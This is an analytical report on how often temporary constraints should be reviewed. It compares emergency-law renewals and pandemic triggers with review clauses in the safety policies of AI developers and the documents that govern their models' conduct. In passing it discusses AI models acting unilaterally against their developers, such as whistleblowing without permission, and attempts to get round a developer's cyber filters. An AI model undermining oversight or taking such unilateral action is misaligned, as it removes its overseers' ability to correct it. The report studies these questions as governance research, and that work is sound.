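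Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 contained two powers that its critics found especially troubling: investigative hearings, which could force reluctant witnesses to give information about terrorism, and preventive arrest by the police. The powers would lapse in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament voted to extend them. The Conservative government proposed a three-year extension, but the other parties opposed it, including the Liberals, who had passed the Act when they were in power. The government lost the vote on 27 February, and the powers lapsed on 1 March. Parliament restored them in 2013, after a gap of about six years.

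### Why Canada's powers lapsed

Part of the explanation is which side needed a majority. Canada's government needed one to renew its powers, whereas opponents of the Coronavirus Act needed one to stop it. But a rule that powers end by default makes a lapse possible, not likely. Britain's control orders also required a positive vote each year, and they survived every one.

Control of the legislature seems to have mattered more. The Canadian government lacked the votes to pass its renewal motion. Governments in London could normally rely on a majority, and an American president renews an emergency alone. Divided control in Washington was not enough to end an emergency in 2019, because the president could veto Congress's decision. Canada had both an expiry date and opponents who could block renewal. This is only one case, and a more popular power might have survived in the same circumstances.

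Experience with the powers may also have mattered. The Canadian authorities had hardly used either power in five years, which made it easier to argue that the country could do without them. In France, the attack in Nice pushed the decision the other way. Both legislatures learned something between the first decision and the next, as Gersen's theory predicts, but they did not learn it from the renewal date alone.

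Legislators also need someone to collect and assess that information. Molloy notes that Congress repeatedly renewed parts of the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, after very limited evaluation. The National Emergencies Act requires presidents to report their emergency spending every six months, but Goitein found that they appeared to have stopped more than twenty years ago, except for emergencies that rest solely on the main sanctions law. A legislature that reaches a renewal date without an assessment has to rely largely on what the government tells it.

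A president keeps extra powers by renewing an emergency, while an AI developer that reviews its own safeguards may gain freedom by ending a constraint. A weak review is therefore likely to leave emergency powers in place too long, but it could lead a developer to loosen a safeguard too soon.

### Evidence from larger samples

The cases above are famous partly because something went wrong or somebody objected. American states offer more routine examples, since many put expiry dates on regulatory boards, agencies and laws. Before legislators decide whether to keep a board or agency, auditors or legislative staff usually examine its records, interview its members and make a recommendation. A full review can take several hundred to several thousand working hours.

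Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, gathered the results of 505 such reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards or laws (about 21%) and renewed 401. Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees, ended 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none in a combined 48 reviews.

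Renewal often came with changes. In a smaller sample of 15 reports, which Baugus and Bose describe as unscientific, reviewers or legislators renewed five laws without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations, ended two, and deferred a decision on one. Ending a board may not end regulation. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, but continued to regulate them through a committee of the nursing board. A count of renewals and endings therefore misses much of what reviewers change.

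The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether similar boards without expiry dates would have closed or changed at the same rate. Its 11 selected states also may not represent the rest. Estimates of savings differ. An official Nevada study estimated that over 27 years Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews. A doctoral thesis found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference could be due to chance. The Texas estimate depends on what reviewers thought would have happened without the reviews, while the comparison between states could easily miss savings that are small relative to a whole budget.

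Research comparing countries offers less evidence about renewal. *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, an early draft by Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015), found that at least 137 countries had declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Bjørnskov and Voigt coded what constitutions allow and used statistical models to look for conditions under which countries adopt stronger or weaker emergency powers. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share requiring a second body to approve a declaration rose from 44% in 1950 to 56% in 2011.

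These figures describe formal rules. They don't show whether a required renewal shortens emergencies, and the paper leaves the effects of the rules to a companion study. Even a study of those effects would have to account for the fact that countries don't choose their rules at random. A country that has recently had a coup, for example, may write different emergency rules and also have longer emergencies, without one causing the other.

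### How long the interval should be

None of this research isolates the effect of the interval's length. A researcher would need to compare similar powers with different renewal periods but the same default, decision-makers and standard of evidence. The available cases differ in several of these respects at once. State sunset reviews usually come every four to twelve years and involve a lot of preparation, while Britain's annual terrorism debates involved little. But the states also assign staff to do the work, so the comparison doesn't establish that longer intervals cause better reviews.

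Recommendations vary just as widely. Goitein wants US emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them. Molloy suggests that even six months may be too long for pandemic powers that Parliament passed in haste. The Miller Center recommends four to five years for laws that Congress passes in response to a particular crisis. It proposes that emergencies a president declares under existing laws expire 60 days into the next session of Congress, so that members have time to consider a permanent solution.

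These proposals serve different purposes. A limit of 30 days forces an early decision on whether an emergency exists, when legislators may still know little about it. A limit of several years lets them see how officials have used the powers, but misuse may have gone on for most of that time. A legislature could vote early on whether to continue the powers, then review them less often but more thoroughly. The cases here don't show how well that would work.

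### Whether renewal is a formality

Strong evidence shows that renewal often becomes a formality. Presidents have renewed emergencies for decades, and British legislators have approved terrorism powers after very short debates. In 2019 senators proposed a stricter rule, under which national emergencies would end unless Congress approved them. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most of them anyway, although there might be fewer or shorter emergencies, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported.

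A study that counts only defeated renewals will miss other effects of renewal dates. A date can influence a government before anyone votes, because ministers who expect to defend a power may give it up or never ask for it. Ministers in London and Edinburgh dropped pandemic powers around the time of renewals, and American states often changed the boards they renewed.

Dates can also prompt legislators to pay attention, though this may take a long time. For four decades, Congress almost never considered ending an emergency, even though the six-month date was already in place. Controversy over the border emergency of 2019 then led to repeated votes. Soren Dayton argued in testimony to a House subcommittee, summarised by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that Congress had taken bipartisan action in nearly every case since then.

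The renewal rate alone doesn't show whether a review works, because some powers deserve renewal and legislators may let useful ones lapse. Judging a review requires knowing what evidence the decision-makers had and whether it could have changed their minds. Neither the 46 renewals of the Iran emergency nor a 32-minute debate establishes this, although a debate that short leaves little doubt that the committee didn't look closely.

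Fixed dates seem to work against drift when a power ends by default and someone independent of its user can refuse to renew it. A prior assessment makes it more likely that the decision will involve more than a vote. The evidence for each of these conditions is thin, and there is very little evidence on rushed relaxation, since most of the cases concern powers that may have lasted too long. Canada's powers did lapse, but the record here does not show whether their absence caused harm.

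### The speed of change

Most of these emergencies also changed slowly compared with AI. American sanctions can stay in place for years while the dispute behind them changes little, so an annual review may come soon enough. The pandemic was an exception, since infections could rise sharply within weeks. Governments managed day-to-day restrictions through faster rules, some of them tied to case numbers, while the six-monthly votes covered the underlying powers.

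Canada's legislators waited five years before deciding again. At the slower of the two growth rates in Anthropic's example, effective compute would rise about 59,000-fold in that time.

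## Emergency rules tied to a measured indicator

During the pandemic, some governments used measurements of the virus to decide when restrictions would start or end. In February 2021 England published a plan to lift its lockdown in four steps, each of which depended on the latest data. That April Germany adopted a law that switched restrictions on and off in each district according to the local infection rate. Both countries also set dates, so in practice their rules combined dates with measurements.

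### Germany's emergency brake

The law was Germany's second attempt at such a rule. In March 2021 the federal and state governments had agreed on an "emergency brake" for areas where infections rose. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), reports that the federal parliament made the brake binding because the states had not applied it consistently.

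The new brake depended on the number of new infections per 100,000 residents over the past seven days, which the national public health institute published daily. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the ruling that later upheld the law, describes the rules. Restrictions began in a city or district two days after its rate had been above 100 for three days in a row. They included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and members of a household could meet only one person from outside it, not counting that person's young children. The restrictions ended two days after the rate had been below 100 for five working days in a row. The scheme took effect on 23 April and would expire no later than 30 June.

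Some restrictions had higher thresholds. Above a rate of 100, schools had to teach pupils in alternating groups, and above 165 they had to stop most classroom teaching. Many shops could admit customers by appointment until the rate passed 150. *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a motion against the law by the opposition party AfD, reproduces the law's text.

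On 19 November 2021, the court rejected the challenges to the curfew and the limits on meetings. It accepted the automatic link to the infection rate because the rate gave the earliest warning of a new wave, gave an early indication of the pressure on hospitals, and was easy for the public to follow. The court also noted that people, who risked a fine for breaking the rules, could find out in advance when the rules would apply to them.

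The court counted the law's short duration in its favour. Legislators had acted on an uncertain forecast, and the court held that the longer a measure lasts, the less they may rely on such a forecast if they could have obtained better evidence. Because the law had already expired, the court did not have to decide how strict this requirement would become in a longer pandemic. The same reasoning could apply to an interim AI constraint, which uncertainty could justify for a while if somebody is working to reduce that uncertainty.

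The court asked only whether legislators, when they passed the brake, could reasonably have expected it to reduce infections, so the ruling does not show that it did. No district was under the restrictions after 11 June, seven weeks after the law took effect. By then, more people had been vaccinated, the weather was warmer and most states had contact limits of their own, so the fall in infections alone doesn't show how much the brake contributed.

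### England's reopening plan

The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) promised that "data, not dates" would guide the end of England's lockdown. Before each step, ministers would apply four tests:

- The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
- Vaccines were sufficiently effective at reducing hospital admissions and deaths.
- Infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put unsustainable pressure on the health service.
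- New variants had not fundamentally changed the risks.

The plan required at least five weeks between steps. Four weeks allowed time for the effects of the last step to appear in the data and for analysts to study them, and the fifth gave the public notice. The steps could therefore begin no earlier than 8 March, 12 April, 17 May and 21 June, though ministers could delay them. The one exception to the spacing was that limited outdoor gatherings resumed on 29 March, as a second part of the first step, only two weeks before the second step could begin.

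*The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (Steps) (England) Regulations 2021* (2021) required the health secretary to review the restrictions by 12 April and then at least every 35 days, the same five-week interval. The regulations were due to expire on 30 June.

The first three steps went ahead on their earliest dates, but then the Delta variant spread. On 9 June the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, published *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), which estimated that each infected person in England was infecting between 1.2 and 1.4 others, up from between 1.0 and 1.1 shortly before the third step. According to PoliticsHome, Downing Street said that hospital admissions might reach roughly the peak of the first wave if the last step went ahead on 21 June.

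On 14 June, four weeks after the third step, ministers announced that the tests had not been met. *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021) reported about 8,000 cases a day, rising by 64% a week. Ministers postponed the last step by up to four weeks, to 19 July, so that more people could have a second vaccine dose. They could have brought it forward to 5 July if the data had improved quickly.

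The last step went ahead on 19 July, although cases had risen to more than 30,000 a day. The UK government's *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4* explained that vaccination had greatly weakened the link between infection and serious illness. Health workers had given nearly 7 million doses during the delay. England had 2,352 COVID patients in hospital, but that figure doesn't show whether the June warning was right, because the warning described what might happen without the delay.

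The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that all four UK governments "sensibly heeded" scientific advice to delay relaxing restrictions when Delta emerged, according to the part of its report reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The inquiry was more critical of the overall response, which its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes as often "too little, too late".

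| | Germany's emergency brake | England's reopening plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Infections per 100,000 residents over seven days | Four tests with no numerical thresholds |
| Tightening | Automatic after three days above 100 | No set rule |
| Loosening | Automatic after five working days below 100 | Ministers decide, at least five weeks after the last step |
| End date | 30 June 2021 | 30 June 2021, later moved to 18 July |
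| Outcome | No district restricted after 11 June | Last step taken four weeks late |

### A higher bar for loosening

Germany used the same infection rate as the threshold for imposing and lifting restrictions, but lifting them required a longer run of readings. A district could come under restrictions on the fifth day of high readings. Officials started counting low readings the day after the restrictions took effect, so the restrictions lasted at least a week.

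Requiring a slightly longer run of readings to lift restrictions than to impose them can strongly favour caution when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a district's true rate is exactly at the threshold, and each day's reading is equally likely to fall above or below it. The average wait for n readings in a row on a given side is 2^(n+1) − 2 days. That is 14 days for the three high readings that impose restrictions and 62 for the five low ones that lift them, so the district would be under restrictions about four-fifths of the time. This model exaggerates the waits because it treats readings as independent, but consecutive seven-day totals share six days of data.

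An AI developer could do something similar with evaluations, tightening a constraint after one bad result but loosening it only after three good ones. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five, requiring three good results would reduce the chance of wrongly loosening the constraint from 20% to 0.8%, assuming the tests fail independently. If they all miss the same ability, for example because the testers never found the right way to prompt the model, repeating them adds little.

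A high bar for loosening constraints means that some will last longer than they should. German lawmakers accepted this drawback for a few weeks. Over several years, the high bar could itself cause drift, with a safeguard staying in place because the evidence is never quite good enough to remove it.

### Waiting for the evidence

England's five-week interval was meant to let ministers see the effect of each step before taking the next. If they had taken two steps a fortnight apart, they would have taken the second before learning whether the first was safe, and they could not have separated the effects of the two. The minimum interval therefore addresses rushed relaxation directly, which neither an expiry date nor a capability trigger does.

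Such an interval should apply only to loosening restrictions, because at 64% growth a week, cases would increase about 12-fold in five weeks. Under Germany's rule, they would grow by about a third between the first high reading and the start of restrictions. England's plan set a minimum wait before each relaxation but had no rule for when ministers should reimpose restrictions, so it was much less useful if conditions suddenly worsened.

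AI capabilities grow more slowly than that. If effective compute rises ninefold a year, the slower rate in Anthropic's example, it grows by only about 24% in five weeks, so a pause of that length between relaxations would mean missing little progress. It is harder to know how long to wait. Epidemiologists had a year of data on how soon infections and admissions rise after people start to mix, but nobody has a comparable record of how soon misuse of an AI model becomes visible after a developer loosens its safeguards. Some misuse may never become visible.

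### The end date as a backstop

Ministers needed new regulations to keep England's restrictions in place beyond 30 June. The Commons approved them on 16 June by 461 votes to 60, according to Law & Religion UK's *Weddings, wakes and face masks* (2021). Because the restrictions had an end date, members could vote on the postponement itself before it took effect, which the six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act did not let them do.

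Germany's parliament let its federal emergency brake expire. That did no obvious harm at the time, because no district was above the threshold. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the federal emergency brake* (2021) describes how, by the end of November, a fourth wave had pushed some regions above 1,000 infections per 100,000 residents, ten times the old threshold. The country was between governments after the September election, and politicians struggled to respond.

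The old brake might not have been the right response either, since far more people had been vaccinated than in April. Because it had expired, a threshold chosen for a mostly unvaccinated population could not trigger restrictions automatically in the autumn, but there was also no automatic protection when infections surged. An end date stops an outdated trigger from staying in force, but somebody still has to decide what should replace it.

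### Criticisms of the indicators

Vaccination made the infection rate a less reliable guide to danger. When Germany's law took effect, only 6.9% of the population had received two doses. England's July figures show how much the link between infections and hospital admissions could change. On 12 July, England recorded 28,421 new cases and 461 hospital admissions. A full week at that level would have meant about 350 new cases per 100,000 people. Germany's rule would have imposed a curfew at that rate, while England was preparing to end most restrictions.

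German law partly addressed this problem by letting the federal government change the rules for vaccinated people, with parliament's consent. In May the government exempted them from the curfew and the limits on meetings. The court cited this power as one reason legislators did not have to weigh the whole law again during its ten weeks. But the exemptions left the threshold of 100 unchanged, so unvaccinated people still faced restrictions based on an indicator whose meaning was changing. England's tests took account of vaccination from the start but were much less precise.

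In the AfD's motion, Brandner and colleagues argued more broadly that the infection rate was inherently too weak an indicator to justify such severe restrictions, and that the automatic rule left no room for measures suited to local conditions. The court replied that legislators could choose a uniform rule after the states had applied the earlier agreement unevenly. It also thought that restrictions for areas smaller than a district would have been less effective.

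A count of known infections also rises when more people take tests, even if the true number stays the same. The German law may have affected its own indicator this way, since it required pupils to take two tests a week and some shoppers to show a negative result. However, the share of tests that were positive was also rising when parliament passed the law, and had reached more than 12%. If extra testing had been the main cause of the higher counts, that share would probably have fallen. England had an independent check because the Office for National Statistics tested randomly chosen households. In July it estimated that one person in 160 had the virus.

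Politicians can also override an indicator or interpret it as they like. In Germany, the states' uneven use of the March agreement shows what can happen when a trigger is not binding. In England, Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) had already found that ministers could not explain why they lifted the first lockdown when they did, according to its *Government transparency and accountability during Covid 19* (2021). The committee asked for numerical thresholds in the reopening plan, according to Research Professional News' *Committee report calls for more openness from government about the Covid data*. The minister responsible, Michael Gove, refused. In a letter accompanying *The Government's second response to PACAC's Eighth Report* (2021), he said the government wanted room for judgement because the pandemic was fast-moving and unpredictable.

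A threshold based on case numbers would probably have been out of date by July, but without thresholds, outsiders could hardly tell whether the tests had been met. An internal assessment before the last step, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, shows how flexible the tests were. The fourth test asked whether new variants had fundamentally changed the risks. Delta by then caused about 95% of cases in England, but officials wrote that the risk it posed had not changed significantly "since the last review", so they were comparing Delta's risk only with its risk at that review. This was reasonable, because their hospital forecasts assumed that Delta would be dominant. Still, a test that compares each review only with the one before can miss a large but gradual change, or lead officials to treat a danger as normal because it was already there last time.

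Dates also influenced the final decision. In *PM statement at coronavirus press conference*, Boris Johnson (2021) argued that a delay until September or later would mean reopening in colder weather with schools back, whereas the school holidays would slow the virus. This was a sensible argument about timing, but it was not part of any of the four tests.

### Why infection counts are easier to use than AI tests

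Public health officials had advantages that AI reviewers mostly lack. Germany's public health institute published a rate for every district each day, so residents, journalists and judges could all check whether the brake should apply. In the United Kingdom, the health service, the public health agencies, the statistics office and other bodies all collected health data. This made the figures harder for any one organisation to distort, though the Royal Statistical Society complained that it also made it hard to produce a coherent national picture.

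The main evidence about an unreleased AI model usually comes from its developer, which can also decide how much to publish. Each model may get only one round of full testing, so a rule that requires three or five consecutive readings would need several separate tests, preferably by different organisations. To make its trigger as easy to check as Germany's, a developer would have to publish the test, the threshold and each result.

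Mistakenly loosening a constraint may also be harder to reverse for AI. A German district could bring back a curfew within days. An AI company can usually restrict a model that runs on its own servers just as quickly, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. A rule for rapid tightening offers little protection after such a release, so the evidence has to be sufficient before the constraint is loosened.

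## What AI companies' documents say about when to review

AI companies publish policies on how they will test and protect their models as the models become more powerful. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their clauses on timing, and the multiples of effective compute in the early versions are largely gone.

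Each policy has to specify when to test a model, when to change its safeguards, and when to reconsider the policy itself. A policy can have a strict rule for testing without having one for its own review. For example, a company could test its models every month against thresholds that had become outdated because nobody had reconsidered them for three years.

The table gives the main clauses, including those from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which replaced the 2023 text, and from the policy version Anthropic adopted in July 2026.

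| Document | When to test or report | When to strengthen safeguards | When to reconsider the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Before a model reaches the next safety level | Regularly, with no interval |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2-fold rise in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | When a model reaches a higher risk level | A "living document", with no interval |
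| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6-fold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | When early-warning tests show that a model is near a critical level | Expected to evolve, with no interval |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | When the company cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | From March 2025, whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
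| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, and after an exceptional rise in capability | When a model reaches an alert threshold | Expected to evolve, with no interval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At each covered deployment | Before release at the High level, during development at the Critical level | At least once a year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable or riskier models | According to company plans for each capability threshold | As needed |

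### When companies test

The early compute triggers differed less than they seem to. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set higher multiples than OpenAI's twofold rule, but they also had three-month clauses, which covered improvements made after the main training run. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months, so both companies would have tested slightly more often than OpenAI's multiple required. OpenAI also promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change. Its clause on algorithmic breakthroughs could cover gains that don't show up in a compute count, provided somebody recognised the breakthrough.

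Anthropic's 2023 tests also had to include a sixfold buffer, so that a warning was triggered while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic would have about two months to react. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round of tests.

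Anthropic's 2025 text let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A trigger that tightens near the threshold focuses reviewers' time where it matters most, but it requires tests precise enough to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well below it.

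Google DeepMind dropped its numerical testing intervals in February 2025 and promised instead to test its most powerful models regularly and to look at any that might represent an exceptional advance. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, includes tracked capability levels. These levels describe what a model can do, so someone still has to decide how often to check whether a model has reached them.

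OpenAI made the release of a model its main trigger for testing. It tests for the most dangerous abilities at each "covered deployment", which includes new frontier models for outside customers, some powerful agents that only its own staff use, and major changes to existing models. The test therefore happens before customers get the model, which a fixed date might not ensure, but also when a delay costs the company most. OpenAI planned periodic "deeper dives" to check that its faster, automated tests were still reliable, but did not specify how often.

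Anthropic moved towards review by date. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models as a whole and explains whether the benefits justify it. These reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new release. Anthropic still tests individual models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes such tests but relies on the previous month's Risk Report for the overall risk from misalignment.

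Under the July 2026 version, a report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, the latest one could describe a situation seven months old by the time the next is published.

The off-cycle analyses are meant to fill such gaps. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination after staff start using the model. It also gives no number for "significantly". Under the fourfold rule of 2025, the increase was hard to measure, but people who agreed on the measurement would have agreed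 on whether a test was due.

### When safeguards change

Most safeguard clauses use capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by letting people with basic training create known biological threats. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

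For the Critical level, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI finishes writing that standard, with no date or test result required. A separate clause on reducing the risk during development still applies, so OpenAI could not simply write the standard and ignore it.

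Uncertainty can also delay a finding that a model has met a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have treated such a model as meeting the threshold from the start, unless staff could show otherwise. The two approaches can lead to different safeguards during those two weeks, even if everyone agrees about the evidence.

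Some thresholds include a waiting period in their definitions. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations would pass before AI met the test. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. It also gives a leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, which could be met sooner.

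Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes "or expects", so it need not wait for the data. The July 2026 version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect further acceleration. Under this definition, a company could come to depend on AI for much of its progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

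Some safeguards depend on the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes using isolated test environments during research, testing alignment and monitoring the model closely when staff begin to use it, and protecting against misuse when customers do. A change of stage is easy to recognise, but it does not prompt a review of safeguards when people find better ways to use a model within the same stage.

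Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, once the company had approved the stronger safeguards that a threshold required, it had to revisit and re-approve them at least annually. This is the clearest example of calendar-based review of a safeguard in the three companies' policies. The clause does not specify what happens if nobody re-approves the safeguards in time.

In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to weaken its protections against chemical and biological weapons, although the details may change. It may depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, but it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. It must also track the changes and report the noteworthy ones, generally in the next Risk Report. Outsiders might therefore learn about a loosened safeguard several months later, too late to influence the decision.

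### Conditions for loosening

The policies cover strengthening safeguards in much more detail than loosening them, and some of the clauses on loosening depend on what competitors do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

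Anthropic has committed to delaying development and deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second condition can end the delay without any new evidence that the model is safe.

The reason for these clauses is that holding back one more model may prevent little harm if a dangerous ability is already widely available. But they also let a competitor's decision trigger a relaxation when the pressure to move quickly is probably high. Neither company has included a minimum wait like England's five weeks between reopening steps. OpenAI's conditions come closer to guarding against a rushed relaxation because they require some findings first.

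Temporary measures also appear outside the main policies. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get round its cyber safeguards while it worked to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. This interim constraint has a stated purpose but no date, and the summary gives no error rate at which the margin would narrow. If the work stalled, the margin could stay in place indefinitely, which would be drift.

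Anthropic used a date for a more drastic measure. In late November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen its protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The date makes the decision hard to forget, but Anthropic judges the evidence by its own standard.

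Companies set dates for building safeguards more often than for reconsidering them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what the company calls public goals, not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to develop an internal method for finding ways round the company's chemical and biological filters that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished in October 2026. A deadline like this can make staff produce evidence that a later review will need, but it does not oblige anyone to hold the review.

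### When companies reconsider the policy

A policy can become outdated even if a company follows it perfectly, because its thresholds may no longer describe the most important dangers. To address this, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for the company to review it, and potentially update it, at least once a year. OpenAI also reviews its list of tracked dangers "periodically" or when it learns something significant. This nominally combines scheduled reviews with reviews prompted by new information, though "periodically" sets no limit on the time between reviews.

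Anthropic has tried several approaches to timing reviews. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to update the policy regularly. That version also required Anthropic to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. In March 2025 the company dropped this requirement and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards.

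That 2025 promise tied review of the policy itself to a capability trigger. This was sensible in some respects, because a model powerful enough to need new safeguards may also be capable of things the old list left out. But if a model became very good at something dangerous that had no threshold, it would not require a safeguard upgrade, so the promise would not lead to a review.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets no date or trigger for its own revision. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes "as needed", and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could find full compliance even if a threshold no longer made sense.

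Anthropic has revised the policy at irregular intervals, without a schedule, according to the policy's changelog and a page on which Anthropic (2026) lists its versions. The second version came almost 13 months after the first. More than nine months passed between the versions of May 2025 and February 2026, but four more versions followed within 20 weeks, two of them only 27 days after the previous one. Some revisions changed very little. The May 2025 revision mainly altered which company insiders a security standard had to guard against, so the date of the latest version does not show when anyone last reconsidered the thresholds.

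### Other companies' rules

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper discusses test timing and policy updates separately, and the companies differ widely on both.

The South Korean internet company Naver offers the clearest example of combining a fixed review schedule with a capability threshold. It aimed to test its systems for the risk of losing control of them every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

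Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models, said it would start full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems that is easier to run than the full tests. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it has passed this threshold, which is rare among these policies. However, a programming score is only an indirect measure of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

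Microsoft relied mainly on dates. It would check its most advanced models for signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months, to catch improvements made after training. Every six months, its staff would also discuss how to improve the policy, though a discussion can end without a decision. Amazon promised to evaluate a released model again before any major update that could meaningfully increase its abilities, but this would miss improvements that users discover themselves.

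### Documents that set models' conduct

Developers also write documents that describe how a model should behave. Some limits in these documents are interim constraints in the strict sense, because the developers say the limits suit the present and may not suit the future.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI "during the current period" of development. Anthropic includes this constraint because people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust. It expects to give AI systems more autonomy gradually as trust grows, and to revise the constitution as its understanding improves. The constitution sets no date for reviewing the constraint, and no level of trust or test result that would require a review.

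Anthropic thinks that Claude might in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options. But it wants Claude to rule out such whistleblowing "at least for now", because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly barred them from acting unilaterally to prevent harm, such as by reporting to outside parties. The reason was the risk of mistakes, which OpenAI did not yet have the processes and infrastructure to manage. The word "yet" implies that the limit could change, but no date or measurement determined when OpenAI would review it.

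Anthropic and OpenAI could turn parts of these explanations into triggers. Researchers could test a model's judgement on realistic cases where they already know the facts, and set a score at which the company would reconsider the limit. A law creating an official channel for reports from AI systems would be an even clearer trigger. Each would be a reason to review the limit, but neither would settle whether to relax it, since a model might behave differently in a test.

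Writing a date into the document itself could cause a practical problem, because developers use these documents to shape how models behave, and a model may remain in use after the date has passed. If the document said that a limit lasted until June, the model might act after June as though the limit had ended, even if the company had renewed it. A company could avoid this by keeping the limit open-ended in the document and putting the review date in a separate policy for its staff.

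Frequent revision protects somewhat against drift, but less than a review date for a particular limit would. OpenAI issued five versions of the Model Spec between February and December 2025, and another in October 2026. Its staff may have reconsidered the rule on unilateral action each time, or they may have copied it forward while working on something else. A short record of which limits they examined and why they kept them would let outsiders tell which happened.

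### From wording to practice

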